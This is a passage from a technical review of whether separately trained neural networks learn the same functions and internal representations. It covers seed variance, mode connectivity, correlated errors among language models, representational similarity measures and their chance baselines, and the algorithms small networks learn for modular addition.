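Two runs would thus have almost identical accuracy but quite different errors. Suppose μ is 20%, there are many classes, and each run is equally likely to learn either feature of a class. Each run is then wrong on 10% of new images. In half of the classes, the two runs learn the same feature and fail on the same images, so both are wrong on 5% of all images. Exactly one is wrong on another 10%. If the errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on only 1%, so the multi-view account predicts partly shared errors.

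Some of the experimental evidence fits this explanation well. Ten runs of ResNet-34, a standard image network, on the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100 averaged 71.66% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.43 points. Averaging their outputs raised accuracy to 76.85%, which could not have happened if the runs had all computed the same function. Allen-Zhu and Li also trained networks on artificial Gaussian data, where averaging generally brought no benefit even though the random starting weights varied just as much. This suggests that random starting weights produce useful differences only when the data can be classified in more than one way.

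The network's size does not stop it from learning every feature. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a single ResNet-34 to reproduce the averaged outputs of the ten networks, a technique called distillation, and it reached 73.74% accuracy. An averaged output might give a car image a small score for "cat" because the car's headlights resemble a cat's eyes, and a network can reproduce that score only if it has learned the headlight feature. Training with ordinary labels does not require a network to learn that feature if it already classifies the image correctly.

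This result and simplicity bias, in which nearly every run learns the same feature, can both hold because they concern different kinds of data. Shah and colleagues built data in which one feature was much simpler than the rest, whereas the competing features in the multi-view theorem are of the same kind. Networks rely on a digit rather than a photograph of a truck in every run, while wheels and headlights are similar enough that the random seed determines which one a network learns. The similarity between two runs would then depend on how often the data contain such closely matched features, and neither theory gives a way to count them in real photographs.

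Allen-Zhu and Li contrast their result with convex problems, whose loss has a single valley. With a penalty on the weights, such a problem has one best solution, so the seed makes no difference. Methods that only combine a fixed set of features solve problems of this kind. Deep networks also have to learn the features, and the order in which they learn them can change the outcome.

### Gradient starvation

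The training signal from an image shrinks once the image is classified correctly, and this matters beyond the multi-view setting. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation and showed in a simplified model that frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. With the logistic loss, an example whose correct class has score z contributes to the gradient in proportion to 1/(1 + e^z), which is 0.5 at z = 0 and about 0.007 at z = 5. Once one feature has raised the score to 5, a second feature in the same image receives about 1/75 of the signal it would have had at the start.

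*Gradient Starvation* (2020) proves that, when two features occur together to some extent and the first is stronger, a network's final response to the second shrinks as the first gets stronger. The proof covers two classes and two features, in very wide networks whose output is approximately a linear function of their weights, trained with the logistic loss and weight decay. An experiment with an ordinary ReLU network of 500 hidden units illustrates the effect. When the two classes formed interlocking curves in a plane, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the researchers shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the classes, the network used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to the training points. Longer training, weight decay and a switch to Adam did not restore the curved boundary. It returned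 when the researchers replaced weight decay with a penalty on the size of the network's outputs, which keeps the first feature from growing so far ahead of the second.

In the theorem, the stronger feature suppresses the weaker one whatever the seed, so starvation alone should lead two runs to neglect the same feature. Runs can neglect different features when two features are about equally strong and the starting weights give one or the other a small lead, as in the multi-view account. Starvation then makes that lead last, because by the time the second feature could catch up, the examples that would have taught it no longer produce much of a gradient.

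## Do separate training runs end up computing the same function?

Theories of inductive bias make conflicting predictions about how similar two runs will be, so we need experiments to answer the question. Most experiments compare the networks' outputs on the same inputs. Others compare the weights, which are harder to interpret but can show when two runs diverge.

### The straight line between two solutions

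Two trained networks with the same architecture have the same number of weights, so one can mix them:

θ(α) = α θ₁ + (1 − α) θ₂

As α goes from 0 to 1, the mixture moves in a straight line from the second network to the first. Every point on the line is a network with its own error rate. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) defines the error barrier as the highest error on the line minus the average error of the two ends. Two networks with a barrier close to zero are linearly mode connected and can be pictured in the same valley of the loss.

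A high barrier doesn't prove that two networks compute different functions. Suppose a network has one input x and two ReLU units. The incoming weights are 1 and −1, and so are the outgoing weights, so the output is ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x. Swapping the units changes both pairs of weights to −1 and 1, but the output is still x. Halfway between the two networks, every weight is zero, so the output is zero for every input.

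To find out when a run settles into a valley, Frankle and colleagues partly trained a network, made two copies, and finished training each with a different data order and different random distortions of the images. When they made the copies at the very start, the error midway along the line between the two trained networks rose to the level of random guessing for every network except a small one for handwritten digits. The barrier disappeared when they made the copies later. For two convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, this happened 3% of the way through training for ResNet-20 and 1.5% for VGG-16. On ImageNet, it happened at 20% for ResNet-50 and 16% for Inception-v3. After that point, the order of the data no longer affected which valley the run ended in.

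The copies in that earlier experiment received different data at every step after the split. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) gave both copies of a ResNet-20 the same batches and altered one copy once. At the start of training, changing one weight was enough to produce a large barrier between the trained copies. Changes of the same size had much less effect after only 0.5% of training. By the halfway point, only a very large change, a tenth of the scale of the starting weights, still produced a barrier. Wider, shallower networks and a slower increase in the step size made training more stable, but neither removed the early sensitivity.

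According to Kwok and colleagues, the *Git Re-Basin* paper and Entezari and colleagues found that runs from different random starting weights can be linearly connected after the units of one network are reordered to match the other's. Some independent runs are therefore much more alike than their raw weights suggest. But reordering did not lower the barriers in the butterfly experiment at all. A better matching method might still lower them, though Kwok and colleagues think this unlikely because the same method does lower barriers between networks with different starting weights. They conclude that the two copies had learned different functions.

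A straight line is a strict test, and researchers have found curved paths of low loss between every pair of solutions they have tried. Such a path doesn't show that the two solutions compute the same function either. *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) reviews evidence that networks along one of these paths can give very different predictions although their loss is nearly constant.

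### Agreement on ordinary inputs

Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, trained 27 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet and found that, from the first few passes through the training data onwards, either nearly all the networks classified an image correctly or nearly all got it wrong. When they were wrong, they also mostly chose the same class. By contrast, if 27 networks each classified 76% of the images correctly and their errors were unrelated, about 20 would be right on a typical image, and for most images the number would lie between 16 and 25.

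The networks also learned the images in nearly the same order. Hacohen and colleagues scored each image by how early the networks learned it, and compared the scores between groups of runs. The correlation was 0.99 between two groups of ResNet-50 runs, and 0.97 between ResNet-50 and DenseNet, a different convolutional design. It was 0.87 between ResNet-50 and AlexNet, an older network that gets 45% of the images wrong compared with 24% for ResNet-50. ResNet-50 first learned the images that AlexNet could learn, then learned others. Networks trained on separate random portions of the training set also learned the test images in nearly the same order.

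Hacohen and colleagues tested whether some images are easier for any learning method by training AdaBoost, which adds up many simple classifiers, on CIFAR-10. The order in which it learned the images correlated at only 0.35 with the order for neural networks. Neural networks therefore share something beyond the data, which could be their architecture, gradient descent, or both.

We can't infer from a shared order how many images two finished runs disagree about, but we can calculate it from the results in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023). Jordan trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 60,000 times, changing only the seed, and the average accuracy was 94.42%. Some images were much harder than others, so let εᵢ be the share of runs that get image i wrong. Jordan found that, in fully trained networks, errors on different images were almost independent.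 For example, 36.2% of the runs were right on one image and 60.7% on another. If these were independent, 21.97% of the runs would have been right on both, and 21.83% were.

With independent errors, the variance of the test error between runs is

(1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

where n is the number of test images, here 10,000. This formula gives a standard deviation of 0.145 percentage points, and Jordan measured 0.149.

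The same sum gives the disagreement between two runs. The probability that exactly one of them is wrong on image i is 2εᵢ(1 − εᵢ), which averages over all images to 2n times the variance, or about 4.2%. Each run is wrong on about 5.6% of the images, so both must be wrong on about 3.5%. If all images were equally hard, both would be wrong on only 0.3%. When one run gets an image wrong, another run has about a 62% chance of getting it wrong too, so the runs share most of their errors, though a substantial minority depend on the seed.

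Jordan argues that much of the variation between runs is harmless. The best run scored 1.4 points higher than the worst, but training many times and keeping the best network would gain little. When Jordan split the test set in two, the top quarter of runs on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other half. The variance in accuracy on an unlimited supply of new images would be about 20 times smaller than the variance on the test set. One seed is therefore about as good as another for overall accuracy. The runs still compute different functions, though, so the choice of seed matters to anyone who depends on the answer for an image that the runs classify differently.

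Fort and colleagues emphasize the differences more. They trained three convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, with accuracies from 64% to 90%, and compared separate runs with variations on a single run, such as earlier snapshots or slightly altered copies of the final network. At similar accuracy, the separate runs disagreed with one another much more than the variations did. This disagreement is still a common explanation for why averaging several runs' outputs works so well, and *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) repeats it. But the comparison shows only that changing the seed changes the function more than slightly altering a finished network does. The result is compatible with Jordan's figures, in which two runs differ on a few percent of the test images.

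### Inputs on which the data leave the answer open

The ResNet-50 networks agreed less as the images became less like the natural images in ImageNet, but even on random noise they agreed more than they would by chance. Hacohen and colleagues tested them on photographs of indoor scenes from another collection, artificial images from a generative network, and noise. None of these had a correct answer among the classes the networks knew, so the researchers measured only how many networks chose the same class.

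Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues, in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, looked at the space between images. They picked three CIFAR-10 images at random and took the flat plane that passes through all three, whose points are weighted mixtures of them. Then they compared the classes that two networks gave to 2,500 points on the plane, and repeated this for 500 sets of three images. With standard SGD training, two runs agreed on the following shares of the points:

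| Architecture | Agreement between runs | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (convolutional) | 83.7% | 95.3% |
| VGG (convolutional) | 80.9% | 93.1% |
| ViT (a transformer for images) | 75.1% | 75.5% |
| MLP-Mixer (neither convolution nor attention) | 66.5% | 82.0% |

Two ResNet-18 networks that are each right on 95.3% of the test images must agree on at least 90.6% of them, so their 83.7% agreement on mixtures of images is clearly lower. The training labels don't determine what class a mixture of a frog and an aeroplane should have, but the runs still assign most such mixtures the same class. The convolutional networks also had decision boundaries similar to one another, while the other designs differed from them and from each other. Accuracy alone doesn't explain the scores, since MLP-Mixer was more accurate than ViT but its runs agreed less.

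An experiment with BERT, a language model from Google, shows a much sharper contrast between ordinary and unusual inputs. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of one pretrained BERT to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small final layer. On ordinary test sentences, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average. If their errors had been unrelated, they would have agreed on only about 72%. Of the 9,815 examples, all 100 runs got 6,526 right and 526 wrong, although some of the 526 were arguably mislabeled.

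McCoy and colleagues then tested the same runs on sentence pairs that require some grammar to judge. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that only checked whether the second sentence's words appear in the first would predict that it does. On such examples, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% between runs, where guessing would give 50%. The runs were reasonably consistent in five of the test's six main categories and differed greatly only in the sixth, where the two sentences share their words but the first doesn't imply the second.

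McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can reach many solutions and that a learner with weak biases doesn't favor any one of them. Checking for shared words usually gives the right label on ordinary examples, so a run that relies on it can score as well on the test as one that uses grammar. D'Amour and colleagues use the term underspecification for cases where a training procedure can return many solutions that do equally well on held-out data like the training data but behave differently on other kinds of data. Jordan similarly finds little real variance between runs in standard settings, but large variance when the test data come from a different source than the training data or when training is unstable.

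*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues also sorted the 100 BERT runs by valley in weight space, grouping runs that a low-loss path connected. This gave essentially the same two groups as the shared-word test. Runs in one group used grammar, while those in the other treated a sentence as little more than a collection of words. Differences in the order of the units probably don't explain the barrier between the groups, because all the runs started from the same pretrained weights. A barrier can therefore sometimes mark a real difference in strategy, even when the usual test score doesn't show one.

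Hacohen and colleagues built datasets in which they controlled how much there was to learn, so they did not have to rely on the circular argument that the data did not determine an answer because the runs disagreed about it. In one dataset, they shuffled the labels of a set of animal photographs, so that no image gave any information about the label of another. A hundred networks memorised all the labels, but in no common order. The shared order also disappeared when networks had to separate two largely overlapping clouds of random points. These networks were still trained by SGD, so SGD evidently does not make runs alike when the data have no common structure to find.

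Agreement between runs also depends on the width of the network. Somepalli and colleagues gave 20% of the training images a wrong label and varied the width of a ResNet-18. Networks just large enough to fit the training data divided the plane into many small regions that changed from run to run. Much narrower and much wider networks had fewer regions, and their runs agreed well. A network that is barely large enough has to bend its decision boundary around every wrong label, and there seem to be many ways to do so.

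### Language models that differ only in their seed

Pretraining a language model many times is expensive, so the largest studies of seeds use small models. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained 45 language models to add to five existing ones, which gave ten runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. The seed determined the starting weights and how the training text was shuffled into batches. Accuracy was generally consistent between runs of the same size, except for two runs of the largest model in which the loss suddenly jumped during training.

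Their answers were less consistent. van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement on multiple-choice questions with Cohen's κ:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. It rose to about 0.7 after 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000, and stayed there. If there are four options and the models choose each equally often, a κ of 0.5 means two runs give the same answer to about 63% of the questions. The early peak is probably misleading, since van der Wal and colleagues suspect that all the models begin by choosing the same wrong answers.

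These runs agree much less than the image classifiers do, but they have also learned less. On several of the harder tests, all the models did no better than guessing. When a model has learned nothing relevant to a question, its answer can easily depend on the seed. The low κ is therefore weak evidence about how similar larger, more accurate models would be.

A finer measure compares the probabilities that two runs give to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) tracks the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are identical. The runs began with nearly uniform predictions, quickly became more alike, then diverged sharply. The larger models slowly converged again, with greater size making this faster, but the smaller ones never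 did. Frequent tokens and function words such as "of" converged faster and more reliably than rare tokens and content words. This resembles the result for images, because the training text contains far more evidence about where "of" belongs than about where to expect a rare noun.

Larger models provide a little evidence too. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) studies the effect of training a model on synthetic data before ordinary text, using three seeds at 3 billion weights. The effect on each category of practical tasks had the same direction for all three seeds. On a grammar test, the effect ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9. With so few seeds, this variation may only mean that the true effect on grammar is close to zero.

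### Shared mistakes of different language models

Most language models in use differ in developer, architecture and training data as well as seed, which should make their mistakes less alike. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

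| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |

The chance figures differ because HELM questions have three wrong options each, while most in the Hugging Face collection have nine. Agreement exceeded chance for every pair of models in the Hugging Face collection and for 97.5% of the pairs in HELM. In the Hugging Face collection, models from the same company agreed on their errors about 7 percentage points more often, and models with the same base architecture about 8 points more often. Accurate models had more similar errors than inaccurate ones, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for shared company and architecture. Some pairs may be less separate than they appear. Two models from different companies gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, though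 Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

The chance figures assume that a model answering incorrectly is equally likely to pick any of the wrong options. But one wrong option is often much more plausible than the rest, and a few questions have an incorrect answer key, so two models could agree on many errors without having much else in common. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) shows how much agreement on wrong answers varies between questions. All 37 models in that study failed the same 160 questions, each with nine wrong options. If the models had guessed among those options, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular wrong answer. The actual share was spread roughly evenly between 23% and 100%, so the models had a common misconception on some questions, while on others their answers were scattered almost as widely as guesses.

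So the models may give the same answer to a question even when they all get it wrong. A plausible explanation is that the training text sometimes favours a particular wrong answer, perhaps because people often repeat it or because it sounds more like a typical answer. Separately trained models would then make the same mistake, and would disagree only where the text doesn't clearly favour any option.

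Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adjust the agreement between models for their accuracy, using a measure of the same form as Cohen's κ. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two models with the same accuracies but unrelated errors. For example, with unrelated errors, two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would both be right on 64% and choose the same wrong option on about 1.3%, a total of 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, the score is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. The full measure also accounts for the probability each model gives to every option.

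Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models in the same group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explains little of this trend, even if accurate models fail only on the hardest questions, because mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Goel and colleagues leave the cause open, and their comparison can't separate the effects of greater ability and increasingly similar training data.

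More recent models also share many of their mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, though a vote can do worse than the best model simply because most of the voters are weaker. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, so on about 14% of them the correct answer was outvoted.

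## Do separately trained networks learn the same internal features?

Two networks that give the same answer, even the same wrong answer, may have computed it differently, so we have to compare their hidden layers to find out. Li, Yosinski and colleagues made an early attempt in *Convergent Learning* (2015), using four networks modelled on AlexNet and trained on ImageNet from different random starting weights. All four had similar accuracy, from 58.65% to 58.84%.

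### Matching networks unit by unit

Li and colleagues recorded how strongly each unit responded across the validation images, then looked for the unit in the same layer of another network whose responses correlated with it most. Some units had a nearly perfect counterpart. Others had none, and these became much more common in the deeper layers:

| Convolutional layer | Units with no counterpart above a correlation of 0.5 |
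|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 92% |
| 5 | 75% |

A unit can lack a counterpart even though the other network has learned the same thing. If one network uses six units to tell faces apart and another uses five, at least one of the six will have no match, although both networks may cover the same range of faces. Li and colleagues therefore trained a linear map to predict each unit in one network from all the units in the other, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. On average, 4.7 units were enough to predict a unit fairly well in the first layer, and 2.5 in the second. Small groups of units in the two networks thus respond to much the same patterns but divide them up differently.

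The method failed in the deeper layers. Under the heaviest penalty, the prediction error was about 0.5 in every layer. The best map reduced it to 0.16 in the first layer but only to 0.42 in the fourth. Li and colleagues could not tell whether the deeper features really differed between networks or whether their maps were poorly trained.

Another approach, called stitching, joins the first layers of one network to the last layers of another through a small trained layer. If the combined network still works, the two representations are compatible. Lenc and Vedaldi did this in 2015 with a network trained on ImageNet and one trained on photographs of places. The combined network performed well, and the early layers were easier to exchange than the later ones.

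### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Stitching works even between networks trained on different data, which suggests that their similarity doesn't come only from sharing a training setup. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks become more alike as they become more capable, even if they differ in architecture, training objective and type of data. The name refers to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind what we perceive. Images and sentences both come from events in the same world, and the hypothesis is that capable networks converge on one statistical model of those events.

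Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that the models that did well on a wide range of visual tasks had similar representations, while the weaker models varied more. They then used the shared-nearest-neighbours measure to compare vision models with language models, checking how much the neighbours of Wikipedia pictures in a vision model overlapped with the neighbours of their captions in a language model. This overlap rose roughly in line with how well the language model predicted text.

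Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of convergence. The first is training on many tasks, because each task rules out the representations that can't solve it and so leaves fewer possibilities. The second is size. If there is a best representation, two large networks can both come close to it, whereas two small ones may be unable to express it and end up with different approximations. The third is simplicity bias. A larger network can fit the same data in more ways, which by itself should make convergence less likely, but Huh and colleagues argue that larger networks also favour simple fits more strongly. Only this third cause concerns the inductive bias of training, and even that bias may come partly from the architecture. If the first two causes explain most of the convergence, we can learn little about gradient descent from it.

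Huh and colleagues back the hypothesis with a calculation for contrastive learning, in which a network learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together from pairs drawn at random. At the optimum, the dot product of two representations is

f(a) · f(b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ] + c

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together and c is a constant. The network therefore places observations close together if they co-occur more often than chance would predict. Now suppose that every event produces exactly one picture and one caption, and that either is enough to identify the event. Two pictures then co-occur exactly as often as their captions do, and a vision network and a language network end up with the same table of similarities.

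Real captions leave out most of what is in a picture, and some sentences, such as a statement of belief in free speech, are hard to depict. The theorem doesn't cover these cases, but it suggests that fuller captions should bring the two kinds of model closer, and Huh and colleagues found that they do.

The similarity was still modest. The highest score between a vision model and a language model was about 0.16 out of 1, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

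In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) argue that similarity between networks' internal states doesn't establish that those states represent real things. If a horse in poor light produces the same internal state as a dog, we need some reason to say that the state represents dogs rather than "dogs or badly lit horses". A similarity score doesn't provide one, because two networks that confuse the same horses with dogs would score just as well. The evidence so far is compatible with the weaker claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

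### Similarity by chance

A score of 0.16 means little until we know what two unrelated networks would score. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that on many common measures unrelated networks score well above zero, and that their score depends on the size of the networks.

Take CKA, and suppose that two networks each have d activations in a layer, all of them independent random numbers. We measure them on n inputs. CKA adds up the squared correlations between every activation in one network and every activation in the other. The true correlations are zero, but on a finite sample each squared correlation averages about 1/n. Squares can't cancel, so the d² pairs add up to about d²/n. CKA then divides by the same kind of sum within each network. That sum is about d + d²/n, because each activation also correlates perfectly with itself.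 The score is therefore roughly

(d²/n) / (d + d²/n) = d / (n + d)

which is close to d/n as long as the layer is much narrower than the sample. With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated layers of 100 activations would score 0.09, and two of 8,192 activations would score 0.89. Real activations are correlated with one another, so the exact numbers differ, but wide networks still start from a higher baseline than narrow ones. Since more capable models are usually wider, the raw scores can rise with capability even if nothing is converging.

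Depth makes this worse because researchers rarely know which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another, so they compare every pair and report the best match. Comparing a 24-layer model with a 32-layer one gives 768 chances of a high score. Gröger and colleagues proved that the expected best score of unrelated networks exceeds the average by at most an amount proportional to √(log M), where M is the number of layer pairs. In their simulations with random activations, the best score was higher for 128-layer networks than for two-layer ones.

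Measures based on neighbours have a much lower baseline. If two networks are unrelated, an input's k nearest neighbours in the second network are a random selection from the other n − 1 inputs, so each of its k nearest neighbours in the first network is among them with probability k/(n − 1). The expected score is the same, which is 0.01 for k = 10 and n = 1,001, whatever the width of the networks. Huh and colleagues reported a score of 0.16, about sixteen times the chance level for a single pair of layers, though theirs too was the best of many pairs.

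Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling. They keep the first model's representations in place and reassign those of the second at random, so that a picture of a dog might be paired with a caption about a bridge. They apply the same shuffle to every layer, compare all the layer pairs again, and take the best score. After many shuffles they have a range of best scores that arose by chance. Let τ be the value that only about 5% of these exceed. An observed score s becomes

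max( (s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0 )

If τ is 0.5, for example, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2, and anything below 0.5 becomes zero. Repeating the search for the best layer pair within each shuffle is important, because correcting each pair separately and taking the best afterwards still produced scores that rose with depth.

Gröger and colleagues then repeated the comparison of vision and language models, with 1,024 pictures and 204 pairs of models. The correction reduced the correlation between CKA and the language models' capability ranking from 0.86 to 0.45, and the corrected scores no longer rose systematically with model size. For Procrustes distance, which rotates one set of representations to fit the other as closely as possible, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For the neighbour measure, it stayed near 0.85. As the language models became more capable, their representations increasingly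 matched those of the vision models in which inputs were close to one another, but not in how close they were. Gröger and colleagues call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. It is weaker than the Platonic one, since networks with identical geometry would also have identical neighbours.

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, doubt that the behavior of random numbers explains why wide models score higher. Real representations are highly structured, and a wider layer has room to store different attributes in directions closer to right angles, so the attributes interfere less with each other. Some of the extra similarity in wide models could therefore be real. This objection applies more strongly to the d/n formula than to the correction itself, because Gröger and colleagues shuffle the models' actual activations, which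 preserves the structure within each model.

### Does anything beyond neighbourhoods converge?

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) argued that this comparison mixed up two differences between the measures. The neighbour measure is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. Either difference could explain why the trend disappeared under CKA.

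To separate the two, You et al. used a global measure that ignores distances. It is based on the minimum spanning tree, the set of n − 1 links that connects all n inputs with the smallest total length. The score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. For unrelated models it would average 2/n, or about 0.2% for 1,024 inputs. They applied it to the same 204 pairs of models, with the shuffling correction. Every pair scored above chance, and the scores generally rose with the models' capability. They conclude that the convergence extends to global structure.

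I think the tree measure is too similar to the neighbour measure to establish this. The tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, so at least half of its links are nearest-neighbour links. The two measures had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the 204 pairs, as we would expect if they mostly measure the same thing. You and colleagues acknowledge that the links in the tree need not be long and that the tree captures only one form of global structure.

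Their test of distances is more informative. They weighted each shared link by how well the two models agree about its length:

weight = exp( −|log(D₁/D₂)| / τ )

Here D₁ and D₂ are the lengths in the two models, after rescaling, and τ now sets the tolerance. At τ = 0.1, a link that is 10% longer in one model than the other counts for about 0.39. At this tolerance, the neighbour score fell to 39.2% of its original value and the tree score to 34.9%. At τ = 0.01 both fell below 6%, but a 10% difference then makes a link count for practically nothing, so any real pair of models would score badly. More importantly, both scores rose less steeply with capability as the tolerance shrank. So You and colleagues agree with Gröger and colleagues that models converge much less on distances than on which inputs belong together.

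### Untrained networks can be similar too

Shuffling removes similarity that arises by chance, but it doesn't show whether the rest is learned. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (May 2026), Usama and Chang gave 800 reasoning problems to 14 language models from eight families and compared their activations at the last token of each problem. The trained models had an average CKA of 0.612, while the same models with random weights scored 0.864. Usama and Chang conclude that the architecture makes language models similar and that training makes them less so.

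The design leaves room for doubt because the CKA scores are raw and 800 problems is a small sample for models with roughly 1,500 to 5,000 activations per layer. By the formula above, unrelated activations could score between 0.65 and 0.86. The chance level is lower when a few very large activations dominate the rest, which is common in trained language models. This alone could produce a gap in the direction Usama and Chang found.

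Chance can't be the whole explanation, though. On a neighbour measure with k = 5, the untrained models scored 0.592 and the trained ones 0.435, while chance gives only 0.006. The inputs may be responsible, because the problems came from four benchmarks with different formats, and a network with random weights still preserves some information about its input. Problems that share wording or length could therefore end up close together in any untrained model.

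Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, obtained a different result for neighbours when comparing Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5 on short concepts instead of whole problems. In the middle layers, CKA was about 0.81 for the untrained models and 0.01 for the trained ones, an even larger gap than Usama and Chang's. But the neighbour score rose with training, from about 0.05 to between 0.18 and 0.30. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the trained models' low CKA to a few very large activations. The evidence is weak because it comes from a single pair of models and 24 pairs of concepts, but it shows that the result can depend on the measure and the inputs.

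So it is not established that training makes language models less alike. But the untrained scores do show that a high similarity between two trained models may have little to do with what they learned, unless the same comparison without training gives a lower score. This problem probably affects the agreement between vision and language models less, because a photograph and its caption share no wording or format that an untrained network could pass on.

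Usama and Chang also split each model at the first layer whose activations let a simple classifier predict whether the model would answer correctly. CKA between models averaged 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. This fits the stitching experiments, in which early layers are easier to exchange than late ones.

### One algorithm or several?

Similarity scores don't reveal what a network computes. For a few simple tasks, researchers have worked out the algorithm that small networks use. The best-studied task is modular addition, adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number p. Clocks work this way with p = 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

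In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 59 and found two main algorithms. Both first place each number a from 0 to 58 on a circle at the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/59 and the whole number k is called the frequency.

In the Clock algorithm, the network adds the two angles. This requires multiplying the coordinates of one number by those of the other, as in

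cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb) = cos(w(a + b))

The network then gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct sum.

In the Pizza algorithm, the network takes the point halfway between the two numbers. Its coordinates are

cos(w(a − b)/2) · ( cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2) )

For all pairs with the same sum, these points lie on one line through the centre of the circle, so the network only has to determine which line it is on, or which slice of the pizza. It needs absolute values for this, which ReLU units compute easily, and no multiplication. The score for c is

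|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The additional factor is a weakness because when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, the point halfway between them is close to the centre, and every answer gets a score near zero. Using several circles with different frequencies reduces this problem, since two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted the number of circles in a Pizza network, it got 32.8% of the sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three. A Clock network with three circles got them all right.

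Architecture strongly influenced which algorithm a network learned. Attention lets a transformer multiply its inputs, and a network with ordinary attention learned the Clock. A nearly identical network with attention fixed to a constant learned the Pizza. On a single circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in this second network's scores, and the Clock formula about 75%. Changing the width or attention strength could abruptly switch networks from one algorithm to the other. Zhong and colleagues also report that small changes to the starting weights can lead to different algorithms on the same training data. Some networks learned more complicated algorithms or ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza in parallel.

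In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) found more regularity on a broader set of tasks. They trained networks to combine two elements of a group, such as the 120 ways to reorder five objects. Doing one reordering after another gives a third, which the network has to predict. The networks learned to represent each element as a matrix, multiply the two matrices, and compare the product with every possible answer. Modular addition is a special case in which the matrices are rotations, and each frequency gives a different set of them.

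The networks consistently used this method, but a group has several suitable sets of matrices, and the networks varied considerably in which ones they used. One network trained on the 120 reorderings used only two of the six non-trivial sets. It learned one after about 250 passes through the data and the other after about 50,000. With other seeds, networks learned different sets, learned more or fewer of them, or learned them in a different order. Chughtai and colleagues call this weak universality, meaning that every network uses the same principle but the details are arbitrary.

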